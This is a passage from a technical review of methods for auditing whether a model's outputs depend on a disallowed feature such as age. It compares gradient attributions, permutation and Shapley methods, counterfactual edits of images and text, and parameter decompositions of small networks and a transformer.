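| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
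| Gradient times input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |

AGOP-IxG had the best figures on all three datasets and was hundreds of times faster than SHAP. On another measure, the share of truly important inputs ranked at the top, LIME beat AGOP-IxG on the linear data and SHAP almost tied with it on the sparse data.

Auditors should be cautious about these results, because the known answer came from the formulas and not from the trained networks. The networks fitted all their training examples, including those mislabelled by the added noise, but were right on only 84 to 92 per cent of new ones. They probably relied partly on the noise inputs, so a method that credited those inputs may have been right. Katakam makes this point about examples the network got wrong, and left them out of the scoring, but it could also apply to examples the network got right.

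The known answer is also the formula's slope multiplied by the input's distance from its mean. For x² at x = 1 with a mean of 0, this product is 2, while integrated gradients give 1, the actual change in the output. The benchmark therefore somewhat favours methods that use the same product.

Another drawback of AGOP-IxG for audits is that it gives extra weight to inputs that matter across the whole dataset. In the small network, with ages balanced around the average and unrelated to debt, it multiplies the slope for d (age) by 4 and the slope for a (debt) by 1. An applicant with a = 3 and d = −1 gets 3 points from debt and 2 from age, but AGOP-IxG scores debt at 3 and age at 8. It can also miss a weak dependence. If the network computed a + 0.09|d|, the AGOP entry for age would be 0.0081. That is below the method's cutoff of 1 per cent of the largest value, so age would score zero for every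 applicant.

Katakam also compared the methods on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit-card default, where the correct attributions are unknown. The test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces a method's top-ranked inputs with their averages, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy falls. Integrated gradients came first on the income data and LIME came first on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data. The best and worst methods differed by at most about 2.5 per cent.

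Like the earlier tests that trained new networks, ROAR can't show what the original network relied on. For four of the methods, accuracy on the income data even rose slightly when the top 5 to 10 per cent of inputs were removed. Researchers still use ROAR to choose methods for audits. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) studied models that predicted deaths across 43,005 intensive-care stays, without a known answer for what the models relied on. They picked the attribution method that did best on ROAR and used it to conclude that the models relied on demographic features. Editing those features in the patients' records would have tested the conclusion directly.

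Tests that don't retrain the model may also fail to distinguish between the methods. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the top-ranked stop reversed the network's decision about equally often whether the ranking came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a related method. Yet the three methods differed on which kinds of feature mattered most.

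### The sanity checks of 2018

Before benchmarks like these were common, researchers often judged attribution methods by whether the highlighted parts of an image looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. They also compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

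When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradients changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the original image, but their ranking of pixels by signed score no longer resembled the ranking from the trained network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the visual resemblance to the multiplication by the input, which carries the image's pattern into the map. They also found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

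Later work weakened the case for ranking methods this way. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that required a trained network to use a different part of the image from the one highlighted in an untrained network's saliency map. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of random noise gets an excellent score on the usual version of the test. They also found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output.

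Researchers still use the randomization test, but they now draw narrower conclusions from it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that plain gradients change greatly when the weights are randomized, but that this doesn't make them faithful. An auditor can use the test to reject a method whose scores don't depend on the model, but passing it is no evidence that the scores for age are right. The mean gradient also depends on the weights, but it gives age a score of zero in the small network.

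## Changing inputs and measuring the output

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and that prediction can be wrong for the larger changes that matter in an audit. An auditor can instead make the change and run the model again. Methods for doing this differ in what they replace the original value with and in whether they keep the trained model or train a new one, so they measure different things.

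### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance asks how much a model's outputs or errors change, on average, when one input no longer belongs to the applicant. The auditor runs the model on N applicants, shuffles the age column so that each applicant gets somebody else's age, leaves the other columns alone, and runs the model again. The mean squared change in output is

(1/N) Σ (output with input i shuffled − original output)²

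Suppose the inputs a, d and r of the small network, which computes a + 2|d|, are independent and standard normal. Replacing a with another applicant's a′ changes the output by a′ − a, and the average squared change is 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing d with d′ changes the output by 2|d′| − 2|d|, and the average squared change is 8(1 − 2/π), or about 2.91. Replacing r does not change the output.

| Input | Mean squared change in output |
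|---|---|
| a | 2 |
| d | 2.91 |
| r | 0 |

The ranking is correct. If d can only be −1 or +1, its score falls to 0 because |d| is always 1. That score is correct for those inputs, whereas the mean squared gradient was still 4.

Most descriptions of permutation importance use the rise in error instead, as Kemp and colleagues did in ecology. This can hide what an auditor is looking for, such as a network's reliance on an input that doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose default depends on debt alone, so the true outcome is a plus noise, while the network outputs a + 2|d|. Shuffling the ages replaces each applicant's unjustified extra points with another applicant's, which are just as wrong on average, so the error doesn't rise and age scores zero. The output-based score is still 2.91, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing who defaulted.

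### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for the disallowed feature. For example, the auditor takes a real application, changes the age and compares the model's two outputs. This directly shows whether the model relies on age for that applicant.

The comparison needs no theory of how age affects debt or income. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers the program receives, and note that only the numbers cause the output. Changing the number in the age column is therefore a legitimate experiment on the program, even though nobody can change a person's age.

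The auditor has to choose the new value carefully. In the small network, comparing ages ten years above and ten years below the average would show no difference. It is safer to try many ages for each applicant and plot the output as a curve. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes these plots, called individual conditional expectation curves, and their average, the more common partial dependence plot.

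A partial dependence plot can hide a dependence because it shows an average. In the earlier network that computes |a + d| − |a − d|, age raises some applicants' scores and lowers others', depending on their debt. If debt is spread evenly around its average, these effects cancel and the plot for age is flat, although age affects almost everyone's score.

### Shapley values as averages over removals

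That network also shows why changing one input at a time can't divide a prediction among its inputs. An applicant with a = 1 and d = 1 has an output of 2. If a and d are independent and symmetric around zero, the average output is 0. Removing age, by averaging the output over everyone's ages, lowers this applicant's output to 0. Removing debt instead also lowers it to 0. The two inputs therefore seem to contribute 2 points each, or 4 in total, but the prediction is only 2 points above average.

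Shapley values resolve this by starting with every input unknown and revealing them one at a time. If debt comes first, the expected output stays at 0, and revealing age then raises it to 2. If age comes first, debt gets the 2 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1 point. In general,

score of i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The scores answer the question of how to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets S, so software usually estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut.

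The result depends on what "unknown" means. Besides the two options that Chen and colleagues compared, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists others, such as blurring part of an image or training a separate model for each set of inputs. An auditor should keep the trained model and draw the unknown values from the whole population, so that a column the model doesn't use gets no credit.

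A large Shapley value doesn't prove that a feature mattered to one applicant's result. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) constructs classifiers in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value plays no role in fixing or changing the prediction being explained. A Shapley value is an average that includes combinations of values the applicant doesn't have, and the feature may matter in those combinations. Comparing the model's outputs for a matched pair of inputs, identical except for that feature, would settle the point for that applicant.

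### Retraining without the feature

An auditor with the training data can delete the age column, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The result shows whether age is needed for accurate prediction when the other columns are available, but not whether the bank's existing model uses it.

In the credit study by Navya and colleagues, models with and without the applicants' personal details were about equally accurate. Retraining would therefore show that the details are unnecessary, but the models that received them could still have relied on them heavily. Retraining can also show that a column is useful to a new model when the bank's model never learned to use it.

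Two models also differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted column. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained the same kind of network five times from different random starting weights on two standard image collections. The pixels' importance scores agreed poorly between runs, and they were least stable for pixels that had weak effects or were strongly correlated with others. A disallowed feature could easily have either property. Retraining is still the right method for a bank that has decided to stop using age and wants to know how much accuracy it will lose.

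### When two inputs carry the same information

Correlated inputs make all these methods harder to interpret. Suppose that x1 and x2 are standard normal and equal in every record. The models f = x1 and f = x2 then make identical predictions, but they get opposite scores:

| Method | Scores for f = x1 | Scores for f = x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one input | 2 for x1, 0 for x2 | 0 for x1, 2 for x2 |
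| Shuffle only what the other input can't predict | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| Shuffle both together | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair |
| Retrain without one input | No loss for either | No loss for either |

Only the first row distinguishes the models, and it uses inputs such as x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5, which were in neither model's training data. Whether the distinction matters depends on what the columns record. If both record the applicant's age, no real change could affect only one column, and both models rely on age. But if x1 is how ill a patient is and x2 is a scanner mark from the one hospital that treats the worst cases, the model that relies on the mark will fail when it is used at another hospital. The auditor then needs to know which model is in use.

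Shuffling is less trustworthy when the training data did not constrain the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling either column makes the model evaluate pregnant men. To measure the effect of such inputs, they simulated 2,000 examples in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two. Those two had the same true weight as three others. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above an input with a larger weight. With linear models, it ranked them correctly.

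A simpler case, in which only x1 affected the outcome, showed the cause of the problem. The random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there were data, but on both inputs in the corners without data, where one input was high and the other low. Shuffling x2 moved many examples into those corners, so x2 appeared important because of behaviour that no real input would trigger. This is a false alarm even by the auditor's definition, which is limited to inputs that matter.

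*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods. In a linear regression with interaction terms, free shuffling gave one input a score of about 220, although the house values it was predicting had a variance of only about 84. Restricting the shuffling to plausible values reduced the score to about 0.72. SHAP also gave the tax variable a value of 448 for a house with a recorded value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, because the calculation included impossible houses with predictions as low as −1,000. The problem was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same data.

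An auditor can check whether shuffling an input has made the model extrapolate by plotting its predictions before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo and colleagues did. Predictions far outside the original range suggest that it has. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores distorted by extrapolation.

### Conditional permutation and grouping

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible inputs by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. The auditor trains a helper model to predict each applicant's age from the other features, then subtracts the predicted age from the real one. The auditor shuffles these differences among the applicants and adds them to the predicted ages. An applicant with a predicted age of 30 might then be assigned an age of 27 or 34, but rarely 70.

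This changes the question. Take the earlier model that outputs the average of u and v, although the outcome is u alone, and let the correlation between the two inputs be 0.9. These are the scores for v:

| What happens to v | Change in average squared error | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it freely | +0.45 | 0.50 |
| Shuffle only what u can't predict | 0 | 0.095 |
| Remove it and retrain | −0.05 | 0.05 |

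Conditional permutation leaves the error unchanged because it preserves v's relationship to u, and therefore to the outcome. Retraining without v even improves accuracy, because a model given only u can learn to output u. Both results correctly show that v isn't needed, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use it.

The output-based score detects v, but conditional permutation shrinks the score. In a linear model, it falls by the share of the feature's variance that the other inputs can predict, which is 81 per cent here. If a bank's other columns predicted age almost perfectly, the conditional score for age would be close to zero however much weight the model gave it. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same effect in a benchmark that reused Hooker and Mentch's simulation. They calculated that the correct conditional score for each of the first two inputs falls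 from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9. Free shuffling gave scores near 0.1667 for linear models and neural networks, which they count as mistaken because they treat the lower figure as the ground truth. For an auditor, the free-shuffling scores were right, because the weights in the formula had not changed.

A simpler version shuffles ages only among similar applicants, for example those with credit histories of about the same length. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that narrow groups avoid strange inputs but underestimate the importance of the shuffled feature. With many other columns to match on, the groups have to be wide to contain enough people, so shuffling produces strange inputs again.

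An auditor can also shuffle correlated columns together, so that each applicant receives somebody else's age and length of credit history as a pair. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) combines this with conditional permutation, because strong correlations can otherwise cancel the importance of every column in a group. The auditor can no longer tell which column in the group the model uses. A group score of zero clears every column at the values tested, but a high score could come entirely from the permitted columns.

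Accumulated local effects may suit an audit better. The auditor divides ages into narrow intervals, moves each applicant's age from one edge of its interval to the other, and records the change in output, so no applicant moves far from the real data. Borgonovo and colleagues averaged the squared changes per unit of distance, and the resulting importance score was the same for the correlated pair as for the three other inputs with equal weights. Like a gradient, though, the score measures the effect of small steps, not of a twenty-year difference, and it depends on the width of the intervals.

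### Tests with error control

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) ran the best-known test of conditional permutation in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. They wanted a method that wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of the inputs that add nothing to a prediction. In their first experiment, each dataset had 300 examples and 100 inputs, five of which determined the outcome. The inputs were divided into ten blocks, and the correlation within a block ranged from 0 to 0.8. Over 100 runs, conditional permutation with a neural network stayed within the 5 per cent limit at every correlation. Ordinary permutation ranked the inputs almost as well, but it exceeded the limit as the correlation rose.

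With the correlation at 0.8, the result held for five other kinds of outcome. Chamma and colleagues also applied both methods to 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. When the network predicted age, conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had found important. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the measurements, but nobody knows which of the 16 matter. When they simulated outcomes from the Biobank's own inputs, both methods kept to the target, because most of the correlations were low.

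A false positive in these experiments may not be one for an auditor. Chamma and colleagues show that, in a linear model, ordinary permutation's score for an irrelevant input is proportional to the input's weight in the trained model. Ordinary permutation therefore flags such an input only when the model has learned to use it, as with v in the example above.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, point out that when a feature adds nothing, the variation in its score also shrinks towards zero, so the normal distribution assumed in Chamma and colleagues' test no longer applies. They propose a correction and an alternative based on the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences in error. They also prove that, for squared error and well-fitted models, conditional permutation converges to twice the quantity that retraining estimates. Conditional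 permutation can therefore estimate the same quantity, after halving, without training a new predictor.

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) introduces the newest test, which works with any trained model and doesn't need separate test data. The test makes two replacements for a feature, one using the other inputs and one using both the other inputs and the outcome. If the feature adds nothing, the two replacements behave alike, and each is equally likely to give the larger error. In simulations with 300 examples and 50 inputs, only one input was useful, and another was a useless near-copy of it. A version of the test with five shuffles detected the useful input more often than any competing method.

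The test is unsuitable for an audit because its guarantee holds however the model uses the feature. If age adds no information about default, the ideal version of the test will find no significant effect of age at least 95 per cent of the time, even for a model that computes its score from age alone. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, one realistic matched pair with different outputs proves that it depends on the feature. An auditor then needs statistics only to estimate how common and how large such differences are.

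### Effects on a small share of inputs

Averaging over all applicants dilutes an effect that occurs for only a few. If the model uses a feature on a share p of inputs, the average effect is p times the effect on those inputs. Suppose the bank's model applies the term 2|d| only to applicants from one branch, who make up 1 per cent of the total. Making an applicant of average age twenty years older adds 4 points at that branch and nothing elsewhere, so the average effect is 0.04 points. The permutation score for age falls from 2.91 to about 0.03 while the score for debt stays at 2, so age would look negligible in a ranking of the inputs.

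The auditor should therefore look at the largest individual changes as well as the average, and repeat the calculation for each branch, product and type of applicant. This works only if the sample includes enough people from the affected group.

A rare value is easier to handle than a rare context. Suppose the hidden flag t from earlier lowers the risk score by 10 points and one applicant in 10,000 has it. Shuffling the column changes very few rows, so the mean squared change in the score is only about 0.02. But the auditor can set t to 1 for every applicant and see the full 10-point drop. The same approach works for a rare trigger phrase or image mark once the auditor knows what to insert, but finding an unknown trigger requires a search.

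### Properties of images and texts

A scanner mark or a writing style isn't a separate column whose values can be shuffled, so the auditor has to edit the input itself. A small mark in a known place is the easiest to edit. The auditor can paste it onto images that lack it and cover it on images that have it. A black box adds another unusual feature, so it is better to fill the space with matching background. It also helps to make the same edit elsewhere in the image as a control.

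Properties such as a person's apparent age are spread over the whole image, so auditors usually change them with a generative model that redraws it. The model can also change properties the auditor meant to leave alone. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editing method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made young faces look old, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the photographs. If a classifier's output changed after this edit, the cause could be age or the apparent beard. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a standard method for changing the medical finding in a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

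Researchers have found several ways to limit these side effects. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) confines each edit to a chosen region, which helps with a local finding but not with a property like age. *PRISM* (2025) runs edited images through a separate classifier to check that only the intended attribute has changed. It also passes unedited images through the generator to check that redrawing alone hardly affects the classifier. These checks are worth copying, though a classifier can only reveal changes in the attributes it was trained to recognize.

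Text has the same problem. An auditor might ask a language model to rewrite a formal letter informally, but the model may also correct the spelling. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a formal letter scores 3, formality adds 1 point, and correcting the spelling adds 0.5. The informal rewrite scores 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so comparing it with the original suggests that formality adds only 0.5. Rewriting the informal version formally gives 3.5 if the second rewrite makes no further corrections. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, the correct value. The method depends on the side effects being the same, on average, in both rewrites.

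Changing a name is a much smaller edit. Economists have long sent employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races and compared callback rates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this design to language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidates who differ only in whether their name is distinctively Black or distinctively White. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute. A name that suggests race may also suggest social class, so a difference in scores shows that the model responds to the name, but not what it infers from it.

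The result can also depend on the choice of cue and the form of the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared hiring, lending and medical applications that differed only in the name, and found that whether the model was asked for ratings or rankings mattered about as much as the names did. An auditor of a text model should therefore use several cues for each group and ask the question in the form the deployed system uses.

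## Splitting the weights into components and removing them

Changing an input can show whether a model relies on it, but only if the auditor knows what to change. An auditor who has the weights can also switch off part of the model and see how the output changes, a method called ablation. Deciding what counts as a part is difficult because one hidden unit often contributes to several unrelated computations, and a single computation often involves many units.

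Parameter decomposition, the newer form of parameter-space attribution, uses training to find components that add up to the model's weights. Any one input should need only a few of these components, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

### Decomposing the small network

The small network computes a + 2|d|. The weights into its six hidden units split naturally into one component for each input. The last column of the table gives the output after removing each component, for the applicant with a = 1, d = −2 and r = 1, whose original output is 5.

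| Component | Weights into units 1 to 6 | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt (a) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 | 4 |
| Age (d) | 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant input (r) | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 5 |

This gives the right answer for all three inputs, including age, which Olden's connection weight score missed. Removing only half of the r component doesn't change the output either, because units 3 and 4 shrink together and still cancel.

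Each component here is a rank-one matrix, so it computes a single number from the inputs and passes fixed multiples of that number to the hidden units. The age component reads d and sends 2d to unit 1 and −2d to unit 2.

Because the test covers any combination of removals, its result depends on how the r component is divided. Suppose someone splits it into one piece that feeds unit 3 and another that feeds unit 4. Removing both pieces leaves the output at 5, but removing only the piece for unit 3 lowers it to 2, and removing only the piece for unit 4 raises it to 8. Both pieces therefore count as needed, while the undivided component counts as unneeded. A method that favors fewer needed components will leave the r component undivided and correctly show that the network ignores r.

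### Learning which components an input needs

Braun and colleagues published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It starts from random components and trains them to reduce three penalties:

- **Faithfulness** is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** is the difference between the original output and the output of a network that contains only the components that seem most important for the current inputs. The researcher chooses how many to keep.
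- **Simplicity** penalizes components that would take many rank-one matrices to build, or that extend over many layers.

The minimality penalty requires knowing which components are important for each input. Testing every combination of removals would identify them, but 100 components have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Braun and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component.

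These estimates have the same weakness as gradient scores for inputs, since a slope can be near zero even when removing the component would change the output a lot. Such errors also reinforce themselves during training, because if the estimate picks the wrong components for an input, training shapes those components to handle it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gave this as one reason for replacing the gradient estimates. APD also needed a lot of memory, because each component was as large as the whole network. Its results depended heavily on how many components the researcher chose to keep.

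Their stochastic version (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns how far it can remove each piece. For every input, a very small extra network predicts the piece's importance g, a number from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × q

where q is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is. A piece with g = 0 may end up at any strength from nothing to full, and one with g = 0.95 can lose at most 5 per cent.

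Training penalizes high values of g and any change in the output after the random removals. If the network needs a piece but its g is low, the removals damage the output and training raises g. If the network doesn't need the piece, removing it does no damage, and the penalty lowers g towards zero. To make the training signal less noisy, the method also repeats the test with removals in only one layer at a time. SPD still uses gradients to adjust the pieces, but it tests their importance by removing them.

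### Toy models with known mechanisms

Researchers first tried both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers and then reconstructs the inputs, which works because few of them are active at once. A larger version compresses 40 inputs into 10. Each input has its own column of weights, so a good decomposition should find one component for each column.

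| Network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |

A direction score of 1 means that the components point in exactly the same direction as the true columns, and a length score of 1 means that they have the right length. APD found the right directions, but its components were about 7 to 11 per cent too short. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra matrix that passes its inputs on unchanged, APD no longer found the right mechanisms, but SPD found them.

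A harder network computes 100 functions with only 50 hidden units, so each unit has to serve several functions. In the weights leading into the hidden units, both methods found a component for each function. Some of APD's components also contained part of a second function, so removing components that should have been irrelevant sometimes increased the error noticeably.

The two methods gave different results for the weights leaving the hidden units. APD split them into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD split them into 50 pieces that act together on every input and so form a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right because it reproduces the original computation more cleanly. But they didn't know beforehand which result to expect, so this part of the test had no independent ground truth.

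SPD also recovered functions spread over two or three layers, although these results varied with the random starting values. APD did not work well with more than two layers.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) independently extended SPD to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers include attention layers, which move information from one position in a text to another. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special symbol appeared twice, and the model had to repeat the item that followed the symbol's first appearance. SPD recovered the two expected steps, in which the first layer marks the item that follows the symbol and the second layer copies that item to the end.

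They also decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two components made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the model's recall of unrelated facts. They caution that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even in small transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablation, which the method also uses in training.

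### Removing the worst possible combination

Random removal was too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained decompositions with random removal alone, then searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. They found combinations whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random ones.

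Random tests can miss this. Suppose 500 unneeded pieces each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Scaling every piece by a random amount typically changes the score by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 pieces that lower the score raises it by 5, but random sampling would almost never try that combination.

Their adversarial version, which they abbreviate to VPD, adds such a search to the training. The search repeatedly adjusts how much of each piece to remove so as to increase the damage, and training then adjusts the pieces and their importance values to reduce it. VPD has five penalties:

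| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output after the most damaging removals the search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output after random removals |
| Importance minimality | Needing many pieces for one input |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that a large share of inputs need |
| Size of the remainder | A large difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces |

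The frequency penalty is meant to separate unrelated computations that happen to fit into one piece. In the small network, the age component could also be split into two pieces, one feeding unit 1 for older applicants and one feeding unit 2 for younger ones. Each applicant needs one piece either way, so importance minimality doesn't favour either option. The frequency penalty favours two pieces because each is then needed for only about half of the applicants.

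Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why removing all the unneeded components together isn't a sufficient test. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text, chosen only to give the right output for that text. Keeping that component and removing all the others would reproduce the model's output perfectly, yet nobody could learn from the components how the model works. These components would fail the stricter test, because leaving in some of those invented for other texts would spoil the output.

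But requiring a decomposition to survive every possible removal would be too strict. In the arithmetic above, the 1,000 small shifts might be harmless noise, and an unrestricted search could still combine them into a large error. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search keep each piece's setting the same across a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in any one text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

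### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large public text dataset. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, but did not split the matrices that convert words to numbers and back. After training, 9,972 pieces were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

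Cross-entropy loss measured how well the decomposed model predicted new text, with lower values being better. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Using all the pieces at full strength gave 2.72, and random removals raised it to 2.84. Scaling every piece down to its importance value, which removes as much as the method identifies as removable, gave 2.99. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9 per cent of its training computation.

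This gap matters for auditing. The needed components reproduce the model's general behaviour but omit some of what it learned later in training, which could include a weak dependence on a disallowed feature.

### "The princess lost her crown"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" as the next word with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible for this prediction, both with and without a search for damaging removals. Without the search, they required only that the model still predict "her" when every other piece was removed.

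Six pieces were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost". Four of them use the last attention layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other two respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. The same six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

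This explanation fails under worst-case removal, although it looks complete. With all six pieces kept in place, a search found a combination of other pieces whose removal lowered the probability of "her" below 0.0005. A set of 14 pieces, chosen by testing with random removals, failed in the same way.

| Set of pieces | Everything else removed | Worst removal found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
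| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Bushnaq and colleagues found the set of 150 by including the search when they chose the pieces. The set's worst-case probability of 0.443 is below the original 0.586, so even this set probably leaves out something relevant.

The six pieces do well alone because removing everything else also removes the parts of the model that make other words more likely. In the full model, further pieces counteract those parts. If a search removes these further pieces but keeps the parts that they counteract, the model ranks another word above "her".

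A second example makes it less likely that the search only exploited noise. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed everything outside the graph of this prediction, along with certain first-stage attention pieces inside it, the probability stayed close to 1. But when they removed the corresponding pieces from the otherwise intact model, it fell from 0.547 to 0.015. This was an ordinary ablation with no search for the worst case, and it showed that the model depended on pieces that had seemed unnecessary.

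Even if a small set of components is enough to produce an output, the model may still use the others. Suppose that one component of a bank's model adds 2 points to an applicant's score because of age, and another subtracts 2 because of a long credit history. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the bank could present the remaining components as a full explanation that doesn't involve age. Yet changing the applicant's age alone would still change the full model's score.

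Worst-case removal can also suggest that the output depends on an input when it doesn't. In the small network, the two separate pieces for r fail the test, although r never affects the output. The test shows that parts of the model interact, but the auditor still has to change an input to learn whether the output depends on that input.

Ablating a single piece gives more direct evidence. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pieces that carry femaleness from the full model, its top prediction changed from "her" to "his", so the piece matters for the choice of pronoun. The dependence on gender is easier to see by replacing "princess" with "prince", after which the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. The decomposition also shows where in the weights this dependence lies.

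The six pieces that were enough to predict "his" were less specific to gender than those for "her", and using them on the princess sentence also produced "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. An auditor who looked only for a component that detects men might therefore find nothing clear, even though the prediction depends on gender.

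### How far the decomposition holds

The full decomposition becomes much less reliable the longer one searches for damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical predictions and grows as their predictions become more different.

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
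| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, removing supposedly unneeded pieces therefore does more harm than replacing the model with uniform guessing. Some of this harm may come from noise that no decomposition could withstand, but Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much better robustness is possible.

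They also tested whether they understood a component well enough to edit it. They chose one that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components, and they call the example cherry-picked. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. With 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general.

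The model is also small, with 67 million parameters, while the language models that companies deploy often have billions. These experiments don't show how the number of pieces, the compute needed to train them, or their robustness would change at that scale.

Repeated runs also give partly different pieces. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) compared two VPD runs on this model that started from different random values. The directions of the runs' best-matching pieces had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. A mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces can be divided among them in many ways, so not every difference is an error. Still, an auditor who reports that "piece 281" carries a disallowed feature should check that another run finds something equivalent.

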